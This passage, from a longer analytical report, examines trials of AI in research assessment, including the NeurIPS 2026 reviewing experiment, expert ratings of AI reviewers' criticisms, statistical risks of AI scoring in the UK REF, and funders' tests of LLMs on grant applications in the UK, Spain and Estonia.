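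More experienced reviewers were less likely to say they had revised their reviews (a correlation of −0.30). Chen, Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these reviewers were confident in their original judgement. That would fit Logg and colleagues' finding that experienced forecasters discounted good advice. But experienced reviewers may also write clearer reviews that need less revision, and one described the suggestions as somewhat redundant. The correlation may also be due to chance, since it was the only significant one among several the researchers tested.

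### The NeurIPS 2026 experiment

Conferences have taken very different approaches to AI in reviewing. CVPR, a computer vision conference, banned reviewers from using LLMs at all in 2025. ICML, a machine learning conference, offered AI feedback on about 4,500 papers in January 2026, but only the authors could see it. NeurIPS designed an experiment in which reviewers could talk to an LLM while they worked. It randomly assigns each participating reviewer's papers to one of three conditions:

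- The reviewer works without AI.
- The reviewer may use an LLM however she likes, with minimal guidance.
- The reviewer may use an LLM with more structured guidance.

Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The system records everything reviewers type, every answer they receive, the final reviews, and the survey responses.

No results appear to be public as of early October 2026.

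The design avoids several weaknesses of the AAAI survey. The same reviewer can work on some papers with AI and on others without it, so researchers can compare her under both conditions. The records can show what she asked for and used, so researchers don't have to rely on her memory. They could also show how often reviewers tell the LLM their tentative score, which matters because LLMs sometimes shift their own scores towards one they have been given.

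Comparing the two AI conditions could help institutions decide how much freedom to give assessors. Structured guidance might make reviewers check an answer before accepting it, as Buçinca and colleagues' designs did, or it might lead them all to ask the same questions.

The experiment could also provide evidence on whether confidence grows through use, but only if the researchers follow each reviewer over time. They replace names with random codes, so this should be possible if each reviewer keeps the same code throughout. They would also need to ask reviewers how confident they are before their first conversation with the LLM and again later. Even then, a reviewer handles only a few papers in one conference and may start with the easiest, so a change in confidence between the first and last paper might have little to do with experience.

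Only reviewers who consent take part, and only on papers whose authors agree, so people who object to AI in peer review will probably be missing. NeurIPS (2026) allows reviewers to use only its own LLM, and only on papers where it is permitted, but some may break this rule. If reviewers in the condition without AI used an LLM anyway, the difference between working with and without AI would look smaller than it is.

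Area chairs may also recognise writing produced with an LLM, even if nobody tells them which condition a review came from. Their assessments measure how useful they find the reviews, not how accurate the reviews are. NeurIPS warns reviewers that authors may have adjusted their papers to get favourable answers from an LLM. A reviewer who trusted those answers could write a convincing but wrong review.

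### Expert ratings of individual criticisms

Whether reviewers should trust AI reviews depends on how often the criticisms are right, which opinion surveys measure poorly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 specialist scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers one at a time, which took 469 hours. Nearly all the papers came from *Nature Communications*, and the rest came from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI systems, which could read each paper's supplementary files and code.

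The specialists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The last column below shows the share of criticisms that met all three standards.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
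| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI systems' criticisms were wrong or unclear about twice as often as the best human reviewer's, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. GPT-5.2 did better than the best human on the combined measure, and the other two systems scored too close to the best human to tell which was better. An assessor who reads such a review should expect about one criticism in six to be wrong or unclear, and should check any criticism that would change her score.

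Part of the AI's advantage may come from the rules of the comparison. Each system could make at most five criticisms, while human reviewers made nearly nine on average and one made 72. The limit forced the systems to leave out weaker points, which could raise the average quality of the rest, although Kim and colleagues consider it a handicap for the AI. The systems also had to support each point with quotations, which would help their rating for evidence and probably made their criticisms easy to recognise.

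The specialists did not always agree with each other either. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance because they considered most criticisms correct. They agreed on significance only 60% of the time. The study also did not test whether an AI can recognise a paper that should be rejected, since journals had published all 82 papers.

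Kim and colleagues found that two different AI systems made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in about 21% of the pairs they compared, while two humans did so in about 3%. A committee should therefore give less weight to two AI reviews that raise the same problem than to two people who raise it independently.

Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel seems more useful than adding several. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review. Of those, 82% were correct, although the specialists rated them as highly significant somewhat less often than the others. The systems also had recurring weaknesses, including limited knowledge of a subfield's methods and a tendency to exaggerate small problems. AAAI's respondents had also complained about this exaggeration.

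### The comparison at Harvard

A newer study reached a stronger conclusion, though its evidence is weaker. Gary King and Steven Worthington at Harvard run rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before journal submission. Times Higher Education reports that they compared 134 of these reviews with ones Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote for the same papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged the AI review better in every pair. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

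The unanimous verdict from GPT-5.5 is weak evidence, because an LLM may favour another LLM's style and may also judge criticisms poorly. When Kim and colleagues tested whether newer models could reproduce their specialists' ratings, the best of three had an F1 score of 50.5%, where perfect agreement would be 100%. The editors' verdict is more persuasive, but if each editor compared all ten pairs, it rests on only 30 judgements. An editor can also prefer a review because it is thorough and well organised, without checking whether its criticisms are right.

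King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop using human reviewers routinely. An editor would decide from the paper, an AI review and the author's reply, and would consult a person only when necessary. The editor would then be the only person checking the AI's criticisms, and would rarely see an independent human review that might reveal what the AI had missed. King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push research towards conventional ideas.

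King told Times Higher Education that he had expected the study to justify human reviewing. His confidence in AI reviews grew because he compared them systematically with human ones, which few assessors get to do when they use AI on their own papers.

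## UK universities and the risk of a changed ranking

A misleading AI review at AAAI could affect whether one paper is accepted, but an AI scorer in the REF could change a university's income and reputation until the next exercise, several years later. Universities may therefore refuse a scorer even if the assessors who use it have come to trust it.

### What a REF result is worth

REF results help determine how the UK's funding bodies distribute about £2 billion a year, according to REF 2029 (2026), the team that runs the next exercise. University guides also use the results in their league tables.

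In their simulations, Thelwall and colleagues counted a three-star article as worth a quarter of a four-star one, and anything lower as worth nothing. If a three-star article earns one unit of funding and a four-star article earns four, a department that submits ten of each earns 50 units. Wrongly moving one article from four stars to three costs the department 3 units, or 6%. For a department that submits 250 of each, the same mistake costs 0.24%.

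The effect on a department's whole REF income would be smaller, because the panels also score the research environment and the impact of research on society. The value of a star may also change. Christopher Smith, the government's preferred candidate to lead Research England, told MPs he expected a simpler funding formula after the 2029 results (Times Higher Education, *Incoming Research England chief eyes simpler REF-funding link*).

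### Accurate totals and inaccurate averages

Under Strategy 1 in the 2022 study, panels would score about 69% of the journal articles in the eight most predictable units, and the program would score the rest. Thelwall and colleagues calculated how this would change each university's results. Universities' predicted total scores correlated with the panels' totals at 0.945 to 0.998, depending on the unit. The correlations for average score per article were lower, at 0.664 to 0.906.

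The totals match so well because they depend mainly on how many articles a university submits, which the program does not have to predict. In the invented example below, a scorer that knows nothing about quality gives every university an average of 3.2:

| University | Articles | Panel's average | Panel's total | Scorer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3.5 | 70 | 64 |
| B | 100 | 3.0 | 300 | 320 |
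| C | 250 | 3.3 | 825 | 800 |
| D | 500 | 3.2 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The two sets of totals correlate at more than 0.999, although the scorer can't distinguish the best university from the worst. Anyone who judged the scorer by that correlation would trust it far too much.

In the real data, replacing the panels' scores with predictions changed the results of small submissions by up to 25%, and those of submissions with more than 250 outputs by up to 6%. Because panels would still have scored most articles, the overall changes were up to 8% and 2% respectively. In small units, even the largest submissions could change by up to 7%. In Clinical Medicine, where the scorer was relatively accurate, a university could have fallen eight places in the ranking. Thelwall and colleagues called the shifts "much too large to be acceptable".

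### The arithmetic of small submissions

Small submissions would be at greater risk even if the scorer favoured nobody. Suppose that 30% of its predicted grades are one star off, and that they are too high as often as too low. The error on any one article is then +1 with a probability of 15%, −1 with a probability of 15%, and otherwise 0. The average error is zero, and the average squared error (the variance) is 0.3. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average grade of *n* articles is

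√(0.3 / n)

The typical error would be 0.12 stars for a department with 20 articles and 0.02 for one with 500, because more of the errors cancel out when there are more articles. About a third of departments would have a larger error than is typical for their size.

Departments in a ranking are often close together. If neighbouring departments were 0.02 apart, an error of 0.12 could move a small department past about six others whose averages had stayed the same. Under Strategy 1, the program would predict scores for only 31% of the articles, reducing the typical error to 0.07 for 20 articles and 0.01 for 500.

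Participants from one unit suggested that a scorer should be 90% or even 95% accurate. The table shows how much that would help if the scorer graded every article and its errors were still one star in either direction:

| Accuracy | Typical error, 20 articles | Typical error, 100 articles | Typical error, 500 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.122 | 0.055 | 0.024 |
| 85% | 0.087 | 0.039 | 0.017 |
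| 90% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| 95% | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.010 |

With a scorer that is 95% accurate, a department with 20 articles would still have twice the typical error of a department with 500 articles scored at 70% accuracy. To match the larger department's error, the small department would need a scorer that is 98.8% accurate. A single accuracy threshold therefore can't protect small and large submissions equally. A very high threshold would also leave few articles for the scorer to assess, since only 582 met the 95% threshold in the 2022 tests.

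The program's actual errors did not fully cancel out. When it was 65–72% accurate, its errors moderately favoured smaller universities, smaller submissions and submissions with lower scores. This is probably because a program with little information tends to predict scores near the average, which raises the scores of weak departments and lowers those of strong ones. Thelwall and colleagues found no systematic shift for or against women or early-career researchers overall, though they found shifts within some units.

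Errors that all go in the same direction do not average out as a submission grows. For example, articles using qualitative methods tended to get low scores in some units, and the program may have learned to mark such articles down. If this lowered a department's average score by 0.1 stars, the error would be the same size whether the department submitted 20 articles or 500. With 500 articles, it would be about four times the typical random error in the average.

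Predicting only the easier articles still left some universities at risk. With active learning (Strategy 3), the final scores would have been at least 97.2% accurate in every unit that could use it, because people would still have scored most articles. But in the worst case, one university's score changed by 14%, although the largest change for larger submissions was 2.6%.

### Risk aversion and equal treatment

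Focus group participants thought universities would resist such changes because they "are risk averse". A department that is equally likely to gain or lose 8% would break even on average, but a loss might force it to cut jobs, while an equal gain might only pay for something it could do without. A fall in a league table can also put off applicants before anyone can explain it.

A research director could therefore have an accurate view of the scorer and still oppose it. Using it for longer might show her how often it was wrong, but her department would still be small enough for those errors to change its ranking. Assessors might also come to trust the scorer while judging articles from many universities, without ever seeing how its errors affected any one university's ranking.

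One way to protect small submissions would be to have people review more of their articles. Focus group participants rejected this as unequal treatment. Their objection is understandable, because a university that fell in the ranking could complain that human experts had reviewed more of its rivals' work. But if the REF used the same procedure for everyone, small departments would be exposed to much larger errors than large ones.

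The funding bodies made a similar choice in 2026 on a matter unrelated to AI. They had considered letting universities that submit to only one unit combine two statements about their research environment into one. REF 2029 explains that they dropped the idea "to ensure parity" and instead asked the panels to take these universities' circumstances into account.

### Whether to ask more of a machine than of people

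The 2022 study estimated that two sets of human assessors would agree on 86% of scores, which is below the 90% or 95% accuracy demanded. If the other 14% of scores differed by one star in either direction, a second panel scoring all 20 articles from a small department would typically change its average by 0.08. Under the same assumptions, Strategy 1 would change it by 0.07. A small department's rank may therefore already depend as much on who sits on the panel as it would on the scorer.

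This comparison supports the view that there is a double standard, but the 86% is a weak estimate. The calculation assumes that the scorer's errors favour nobody, whereas in the tests they moderately favoured smaller and lower-scoring submissions. Assessors can also correct one another's habits through discussion, so their mistakes may cancel out more fully than the scorer's.

Panels could also save time by scoring half of the articles and doubling the result. Thelwall and colleagues found that, in the most predictable units, this would have changed large universities' results more than the scorer did. If the REF had to reduce its panels' work, rejecting the scorer could therefore lead it to use a worse method.

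However, there are good reasons to hold an AI scorer to a higher standard than panel members. Panel members make different mistakes from one another, while a single program may repeat the same mistake across thousands of articles. Universities can also change their behaviour to suit the program once they know what raises its scores, as Thelwall and colleagues warned.

People can also answer for their decisions in ways a program can't. When the Estonian Research Council planned to test AI on funding applications, Mari Moora, a vice-rector at the University of Tartu, argued that human experts declare conflicts of interest and risk their reputations if they behave badly, whereas it is hard to know what an AI's assessment is based on. ERR News' *Prorector* reports that she also asked how an applicant could meaningfully challenge a decision that AI had influenced. In the REF, though, authors never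 learn their articles' scores, so even human assessors seldom have to justify a score to them.

If the scorer's errors were random and no larger than the differences between two panels, it would be hard to justify holding it to a stricter standard than the panels. A stricter standard makes more sense for errors that repeatedly hurt the same kind of department, because those don't cancel out within a submission or over several exercises. To find out which kind dominates, the REF could have two panels independently score the same sample of submissions and compare the resulting shifts in rank and funding with those the scorer causes. Universities could then discuss how many places or pounds they were willing to risk, which they can't do from the percentage of correct article grades.

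### The exam grades of 2020

People in England had already rejected grades that were reasonable on average. When the government cancelled exams in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank their students in every subject. A statistical formula then assigned the final grades, mainly by matching each school's ranking to the grades its students had earned in previous years.

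Ofqual's formula kept the national results close to those of 2019. But about 39% of A-level grades, which decide most university places in England, were lower than the teachers' estimates. A strong student at a school with poor past results could lose a university place because of how earlier students had done. Ofqual withdrew the formula four days after students received their grades. Students then got their teacher's estimate, or the formula's grade if it was higher. Many students thought this was fairer, but it raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* to well over a third, from about a quarter in 2019.

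Ofqual had also tried something like the extra human review that the REF focus groups rejected. Past results are a poor guide to how a very small class will perform, so the formula gave more weight to teachers' estimates in small classes and relied on them entirely in the smallest. Those estimates were usually higher, and private schools had more small classes. Critics therefore saw this adjustment as favouring private schools.

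The students could see exactly how much the formula had lowered their grades, because each had a teacher's grade to compare with. Under Strategy 1, nobody would read the articles left to the scorer, so a university that fell in the ranking could never find out whether the scorer had caused the fall. That might make a protest harder to organise, though universities that suspected the scorer would also be harder to reassure.

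### Support and opposition inside universities

By 2025, universities could use LLMs to score their own research without waiting for the REF to adopt them. Research England commissioned *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025), a study of how universities were using generative AI. The team surveyed academics and interviewed senior leaders. In *Pause for REFlection* (2025), published by the higher education think tank HEPI while the study was under way, the team described consulting research leaders and REF specialists at 17 institutions.

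The vast majority of academics did not want AI used to assess the REF, according to Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029*. Senior staff were generally more supportive. Liam Earney is a managing director at Jisc, the universities' digital services body, which helped write the research report. He adds in *Generative AI and the REF* that academics were sceptical about almost every part of the exercise, with strong disagreement reaching 70% or more in some areas. Several pro-vice-chancellors, by contrast, told the researchers that generative AI was here to stay and that universities had to learn to use it responsibly.

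Leaders and academics may differ partly because leaders have to find the staff and money for an expensive exercise, while academics face having their work graded by a machine. But the report compares interviews with survey answers, and people may choose their words differently when talking to a researcher than when filling in a form. It also doesn't show whether academics who had used an AI scorer were less opposed than those who had not.

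The sample is also weighted towards the Russell Group, a group of large research universities. Gadd and Parsons point out in *Before we automate REF there are three issues we need to talk* that half of the interviewees worked at these universities, which make up only about 15% of the institutions submitting to the REF. The report itself found that universities with more resources experimented more with AI, so the interviews probably make AI use seem more common, and perhaps more welcome, than it was at a typical university.

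Gadd and Parsons also criticise the report for presenting an AI-enabled REF as inevitable. The report team's earlier HEPI article described higher education's "seemingly unstoppable colonisation by artificial intelligence". The team's expectations may have influenced how it interpreted the interviews. They are less likely to explain the survey's finding of strong opposition to the future the team expected.

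### Quiet use before submission

Earney writes that some universities were already using generative AI to search for evidence of their research's impact, draft parts of their submissions, and review or score research outputs. Others were building their own tools. Most universities had no formal guidance, and many staff did not know how much AI their own institution was using.

A university can sensibly use a scorer in private and still oppose its use by a REF panel. In private, it can choose the tool, ignore any score it dislikes and keep the results to itself. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to accept a model when they could adjust its predictions. A university would have no such control over a panel's scorer, and the scorer's mistakes could help its competitors.

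Private scoring can still influence the REF, even if humans assign all of the panel's scores. If a university uses an LLM to help decide which articles to submit, the panel may never see a good article that the model scored too low. If many universities use similar models, they may leave out the same kinds of work.

This use is also a poor way to learn how far to trust a scorer. Staff can't judge an AI's record if they don't know that it produced the scores, and even staff who know this will not find out how the panel scored each article. A department with good overall results might credit the scorer even if the results were good because its researchers wrote good articles. Without feedback, staff may judge the scorer by how often it agrees with them, as Lu and Yin's participants did.

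Some universities have since published rules. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI to help model a submission and draft text, but leaves all decisions about research quality and selection to people. LSE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in REF Preparations* lists early tasks that AI may support, such as finding eligible outputs and writing first drafts. The REF-AI report recommended that every university publish such a policy and require staff to disclose their use of AI.

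A professor quoted in Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* feared that drafting with AI would make universities' statements about their research environment indistinguishable. Those statements will count for 20% of an institution's overall score in 2029. If AI polishing hides real differences between universities, human panels may find them harder to rank even without an AI scorer.

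The REF-AI report also recommended a human verification step, to confirm that final judgements rest on academic expertise. Gadd and Parsons worry that experts who mostly check AI output will get less practice in reading research closely, and that eventually few people will be able to check the output properly. In a comment on their article, the computer scientist Nicholas Caldwell predicted that reviewers who saw an LLM's suggested grade would probably follow it. The radiologists in Milan followed the AI in about a third of the cases where it was wrong, even when they had already made their own reading. A verification step could therefore reassure universities without protecting them from many of the scorer's mistakes.

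### The rules for REF 2029

The REF team published its final guidance and panel criteria on 11 November 2026, two years before universities have to submit. *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026), a summary by the consultancy Research Consulting, describes the approach to AI as cautious. The assessment process may use AI only for internal administration, and people will judge the quality of research.

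Some panels may still consult citation data. Roberts notes that the medical, life science, physical science and engineering panels will use it in different ways, but only one social science sub-panel will use it and the arts and humanities panels will not. Assessors in some subjects will therefore be able to see citation counts but no AI score, although Thelwall found that ChatGPT's scores tracked departmental quality better than early citation data did in most units.

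There is a case for treating citation counts and predicted grades differently. Assessors know what a citation count is, can check it, and are unlikely to mistake it for a grade. A predicted grade uses the same scale as their own decision, so it could anchor that decision more strongly. But citation counts can also mislead assessors, so the REF would need to compare how each affects their scores to know which is safer.

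According to Roberts's account of the rules, assessors will not have AI predictions to help them score articles in REF 2029. They therefore cannot gain confidence in a scorer by using it for that purpose, so REF 2029 will not test the idea from the 2022 focus groups.

The exercise after 2029 may not change this quickly either. Catriona Firth, interim head of research environment at Research England, said the REF was "not the place to experiment" with AI because so much money was at stake (Times Higher Education, *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*, 2026). She said the funders would not adopt anything radically different without testing it first, and she expected social acceptability to be a large challenge.

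The funders could test a scorer without putting any university's money at risk by running it on the 2029 articles after the panels had fixed their scores. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* reports that UK Research and Innovation, Research England's parent body, is taking a similar approach to grants, starting with past applications. For the REF, the funders would have to decide in advance to keep the scores of individual articles until the test was done, since those from 2021 were destroyed. Researchers could then calculate how far the scorer would have moved each university in the rankings.

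Researchers could study trust by asking some panel members to rate their confidence in the scorer, showing them its predictions for articles they had already scored, and then asking again. They could also show the same people which universities would have gained or lost places in the ranking under the scorer's predictions. An assessor impressed by the predictions for single articles might become less confident after seeing a small department fall eight places.

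## Research funders testing AI on grant applications

REF panels will judge articles without AI scores in 2029, but some research funders have already tried AI on grant applications. A Spanish foundation uses it to help reject weak proposals, while national funders in the UK and Estonia are testing it first on applications they have already decided.

### More applications and too few reviewers

Applications to 12 research funders were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* lists increases from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

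Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who published the figures, think AI has played a part but say nobody can yet pinpoint how much. Financial pressure is another likely cause. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, notes that finances have tightened and that researchers are under more pressure to win certain grants. Wider eligibility may also raise application numbers. The European Research Council received 60% more applications for its Starting Grants in October 2026 than a year earlier, after opening the competition to people who had only just finished a doctorate and to those up to ten years past it (ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies*).

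It is also unclear whether the extra applications are weak. Rees and Wilsdon report that the share falling below the quality threshold dropped from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. If that is typical, a scorer that removed only applications below the threshold would remove about one in twenty. But Mari Moora, the University of Tartu vice-rector who objected to Estonia's plans, has sat on a European Research Council panel and told ERR News that average quality had not risen and that many applications were dull and probably written by AI.

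Applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public funder, rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it awarded halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Academics turn down about nine in ten of UKRI's requests to review, according to a personal communication cited in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026).

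### What reviewers may do with AI

Wellcome's *Funders joint statement* bars reviewers from entering confidential applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews. The funders may process applications with tools they have checked for security, but they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. The Australian Research Council banned generative AI from peer review in 2023 after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written (STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*).

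Reviewers who obey such rules can't get to know an AI scorer by trying it on the applications they are judging unless the funder supplies one. Some probably don't obey them. Srednja.hr's *'Packa' znanstvenicima koji ocjenjuju projekte* reports that the appeals committee of the Croatian Science Foundation said in September 2026 that it had good reason to suspect reviewers had used AI to write their reviews. Secret use may well change those reviewers' confidence in AI, but the funder has no record to check whether the change was justified.

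### UKRI's retrospective trial

UKRI announced eight measures in September 2026 to speed up its decisions, having promised to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. One of the measures is AI-assisted assessment. According to the announcement, this will begin with a trial in which the UK Metascience Unit compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. UKRI also promises to keep human judgement central to funding decisions.

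A trial of this kind can show how closely the AI's ranking matches the reviewers', and how many successful applications the AI would have rejected at a given cut-off. It can also show whether the AI marks down women, small universities or unusual methods more than the reviewers did. UKRI can repeat the test with a different model or different instructions without any applicant losing a grant. It should keep some applications back for a final check, because if it tries many combinations of model and instructions, the one that does best on one set of applications will usually do worse on the next.

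Testing an AI scorer on past applications can't show how assessors will respond when they see its score during review. They may move their own scores towards it, ignore it or read the application less carefully, and none of this happens when the decision has already been made. Once applicants know that an AI will read their proposals, they may also write to score well with it, so a scorer that worked on applications from 2023 could do worse on those from 2028.

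According to the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, a UKRI-funded team from the Open University, Sheffield and Salford set out to test an LLM in four roles on old grant applications. The roles were picking out low-quality proposals, acting as a third reviewer, combining the other reviewers' opinions, and running as a set of specialised programs that each score one criterion. According to the University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?*, the team also planned to study the effects on equality and diversity.

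### Six models and 2,267 applications

The project's first large result appeared in September 2026. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs score 2,267 applications from four UKRI competitions held in 2023, two in social science and two in engineering and physical sciences. UKRI required all six to be open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, and kept the applications in a secure system cut off from the internet.

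The models used UKRI's published criteria. They received only the vision and approach sections of each application, so they had little information for judging the applicants' team or budget. The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which the researchers had chosen as their main model before the tests. It scored each application ten times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the results.

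The averages were too high and too close together to use as grades. In one engineering competition, the reviewers' scores had a mean of 4.37 out of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared rankings:

| | Gemma and the average human score | Gemma and one person's score | Two people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
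| Initial reviewers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Panel members | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The model is slightly worse than a human reviewer when both are compared with a single reviewer's scores (0.19 against 0.24). The model's 0.26 is not comparable with the reviewer's 0.24 because it measures agreement with an average of several scores. An average is steadier than a single score, so anyone's ranking will match it better.

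The AI falls much further behind panel members, who choose between the shortlisted applications. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panel members agree more because they use the scale more consistently. However, each panel member sees the reviewers' scores and comments before giving a preliminary score, so part of their 0.38 agreement may come from reading the same reviews.

A correlation of 0.26 is a weak basis for rejecting applications. If a funder received 1,000 applications and used a scorer with that correlation to flag the weakest 200, the flagged group would contain about 63 of the 200 that reviewers would have rated lowest and about 21 of the 200 they would have rated highest, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Flagging at random would catch 40 of each. The scorer is clearly better than random selection, but without a human check the funder would reject about a tenth of the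 best-rated applications.

A larger model, or one that saw the whole application, might or might not do better. When Sandström and Thelwall tested Gemma on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, its scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' when it read only the title and summary, and 0.24 when it read the full text. They also cite earlier work in which medium-sized models judged research nearly as well as ChatGPT did.

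### When the reviewers disagree with each other

Grant reviewers disagree a great deal. Sandström and Thelwall cite correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 between reviewers at large American and European funders. In Croatia, the foundation asked reviewers to reconcile scores that were far apart, but many kept their original scores, and the averages sometimes still differed by six points or more.

This limits how well any scorer can do in a retrospective trial. Suppose each reviewer's score combines an opinion that all reviewers share with an error of her own, and that the errors are independent. If two reviewers' scores correlate at *r*, a perfect scorer, which knew the shared opinion exactly, would correlate with the average of *k* reviewers at

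√(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With *r* at 0.24, the perfect scorer would reach only 0.49 against one reviewer and 0.70 against the average of three. Gemma's results of 0.19 and 0.26 are both a little under 40% of those limits, so its correlation with the shared opinion would be just under 0.4. That is higher than the raw figures but lower than the 0.49 for a single reviewer, and the estimate depends on assumptions that nobody has checked for these applications.

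An assessor would be unlikely to discover any of this by using the scorer. The correlations imply that two reviewers would agree on which of two applications is better roughly 58% of the time, and a reviewer and Gemma roughly 56% of the time. The assessor would have to compare her judgments with each on several thousand pairs of applications before she could reliably tell the model from a colleague. Within one funding round, her opinion of the scorer would depend mostly on luck or on how persuasive its explanations were.

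The shared opinion may also be wrong. Wennerås and Wold showed in 1997 that women who submitted the Swedish applications had needed to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores. In a trial that measured only agreement, an AI scorer would have done better by copying that bias. Wennerås and Wold found it by comparing the scores with the applicants' publication records. UKRI would need similar outside evidence to find out whether its own past decisions are a fair standard.

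Later success is an imperfect alternative because it covers only funded applications. Thelwall and colleagues point out that a good project can also fail through bad luck, for instance when a promising vaccine turns out to have side effects.

### Checking each rejection at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona went further than a retrospective trial and used AI in a live competition for biomedical research. Its reviewers had complained about receiving immature proposals. López-Verdeguer and Carbonell Cortés, with five colleagues, describe the pilot in *AI assisted pre screening of biomedical research proposals* (2024). It worked in this order:

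1. Three language models, trained on past applications, flag the proposals with a low chance of success.
2. Two people take a quick look at each flagged proposal.
3. If both agree that it is weak, the foundation rejects it.
4. All other proposals go to full review, normally by three experts.

Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round, the models flagged 122 of 714 applications. Human checkers reinstated 46 of those and rejected the other 76. Of the 638 applications that went to full review, 34 received funding.

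The two checkers overturned 38% of the AI's rejections, so they were clearly not approving every one. But a rejection is overturned if either checker objects, which means each may have disagreed with the AI less often than that. If they never objected to the same proposal, they disagreed in an average of 19% of their checks. Some of the overturned rejections may also have been correct, because a cautious checker will let a doubtful proposal through when the experts are going to read it anyway.

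In the pilot, rejecting 76 proposals avoided 228 full reviews, at three each, but checking the 122 flagged proposals twice took 244 quick readings. This saved the foundation time only because a quick reading is much shorter than a full review.

The foundation also can't easily tell whether the 76 rejections were right, because no expert reviewed those proposals in full. If those proposals had been as good as the rest, about four would have won funding. To find out, the foundation could send a few of them, chosen at random, for full review without telling the experts which ones they were. It could also slip some unflagged proposals into the checkers' pile. If checkers rejected more of the flagged proposals than of equally weak unflagged ones, the flag would be influencing them.

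The foundation was satisfied enough with AI prescreening to make it a regular practice, with added safeguards. Science|Business reports that its evaluators were sceptical, partly because such models can't explain their decisions. The people who decided to keep the system had seen its overall results, whereas evaluators see mainly the proposals that pass the prescreening, so they can't tell whether the AI has improved the selection.

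### The cost of leaving out the human check

CRANE, a UKRI-funded network of cybersecurity researchers, offered about £580,000 in total for small research projects through its call *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*. AI rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days after that article, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that the network would reassess every application.

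CRANE (2026) had given applicants some warning. It wrote in the call document that it might use AI tools in the "initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. An applicant could reasonably have concluded from this that a person would review her proposal. But if the AI rejects a proposal first, no reviewer is accountable for the result, and the panel ranks only the remaining proposals. In the same document, CRANE invited research on how to avoid automation bias and keep people in control.

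Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, so the backlash is not evidence that the AI chose badly. The reassessment could show whether it did if the new reviewers don't know which proposals the AI had rejected. But it will probably take more reviewer time than the triage saved.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI decisions might be acceptable on their own for small grants, where expert review is expensive relative to the award. CRANE's grants were at most £50,000 each, and academics still objected. Applicants may care less about the size of the grant than about whether a person has read their application.

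### Estonia's trial run

In Estonia, the argument over AI scoring began before any AI score could affect a decision. The Estonian Research Council uses three assessors for every application, which its director, Kristiina Tõnnisson, says takes enormous resources (ERR Novaator's *Euroopa tippgrantide sõel tiheneb, Eesti kaalub teadlastele lisatuge*). In November 2026, Moora objected to the council's plan to test AI, and ERR News reported the objections and Tõnnisson's reply.

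Moora asked who would answer for an AI's assessment and how an applicant could challenge it. She complained that the council's letter to researchers did not explain whether the experiment was a research study, a technical test or the start of a new assessment method. She could not tell what task the AI would perform, how it would fit in with expert review, or how the council would judge the results. She also asked whether outside companies would process the applications, which can contain unpublished ideas, and whether the AI would treat different fields and risky or unconventional proposals fairly. She said she was not against using AI.

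Tõnnisson replied that this was only a trial run for an experiment and involved projects that experts had already evaluated. The lead researchers had asked their teams for objections and received none. The LLMs ran in closed environments. The council had considered a system of its own, but tools made specifically for Estonia performed considerably worse. On original ideas, she said the trial was meant to show where AI struggles. She expected the first conclusions before Christmas, and the council had not yet decided anything, according to ERR's *Prorektor*.

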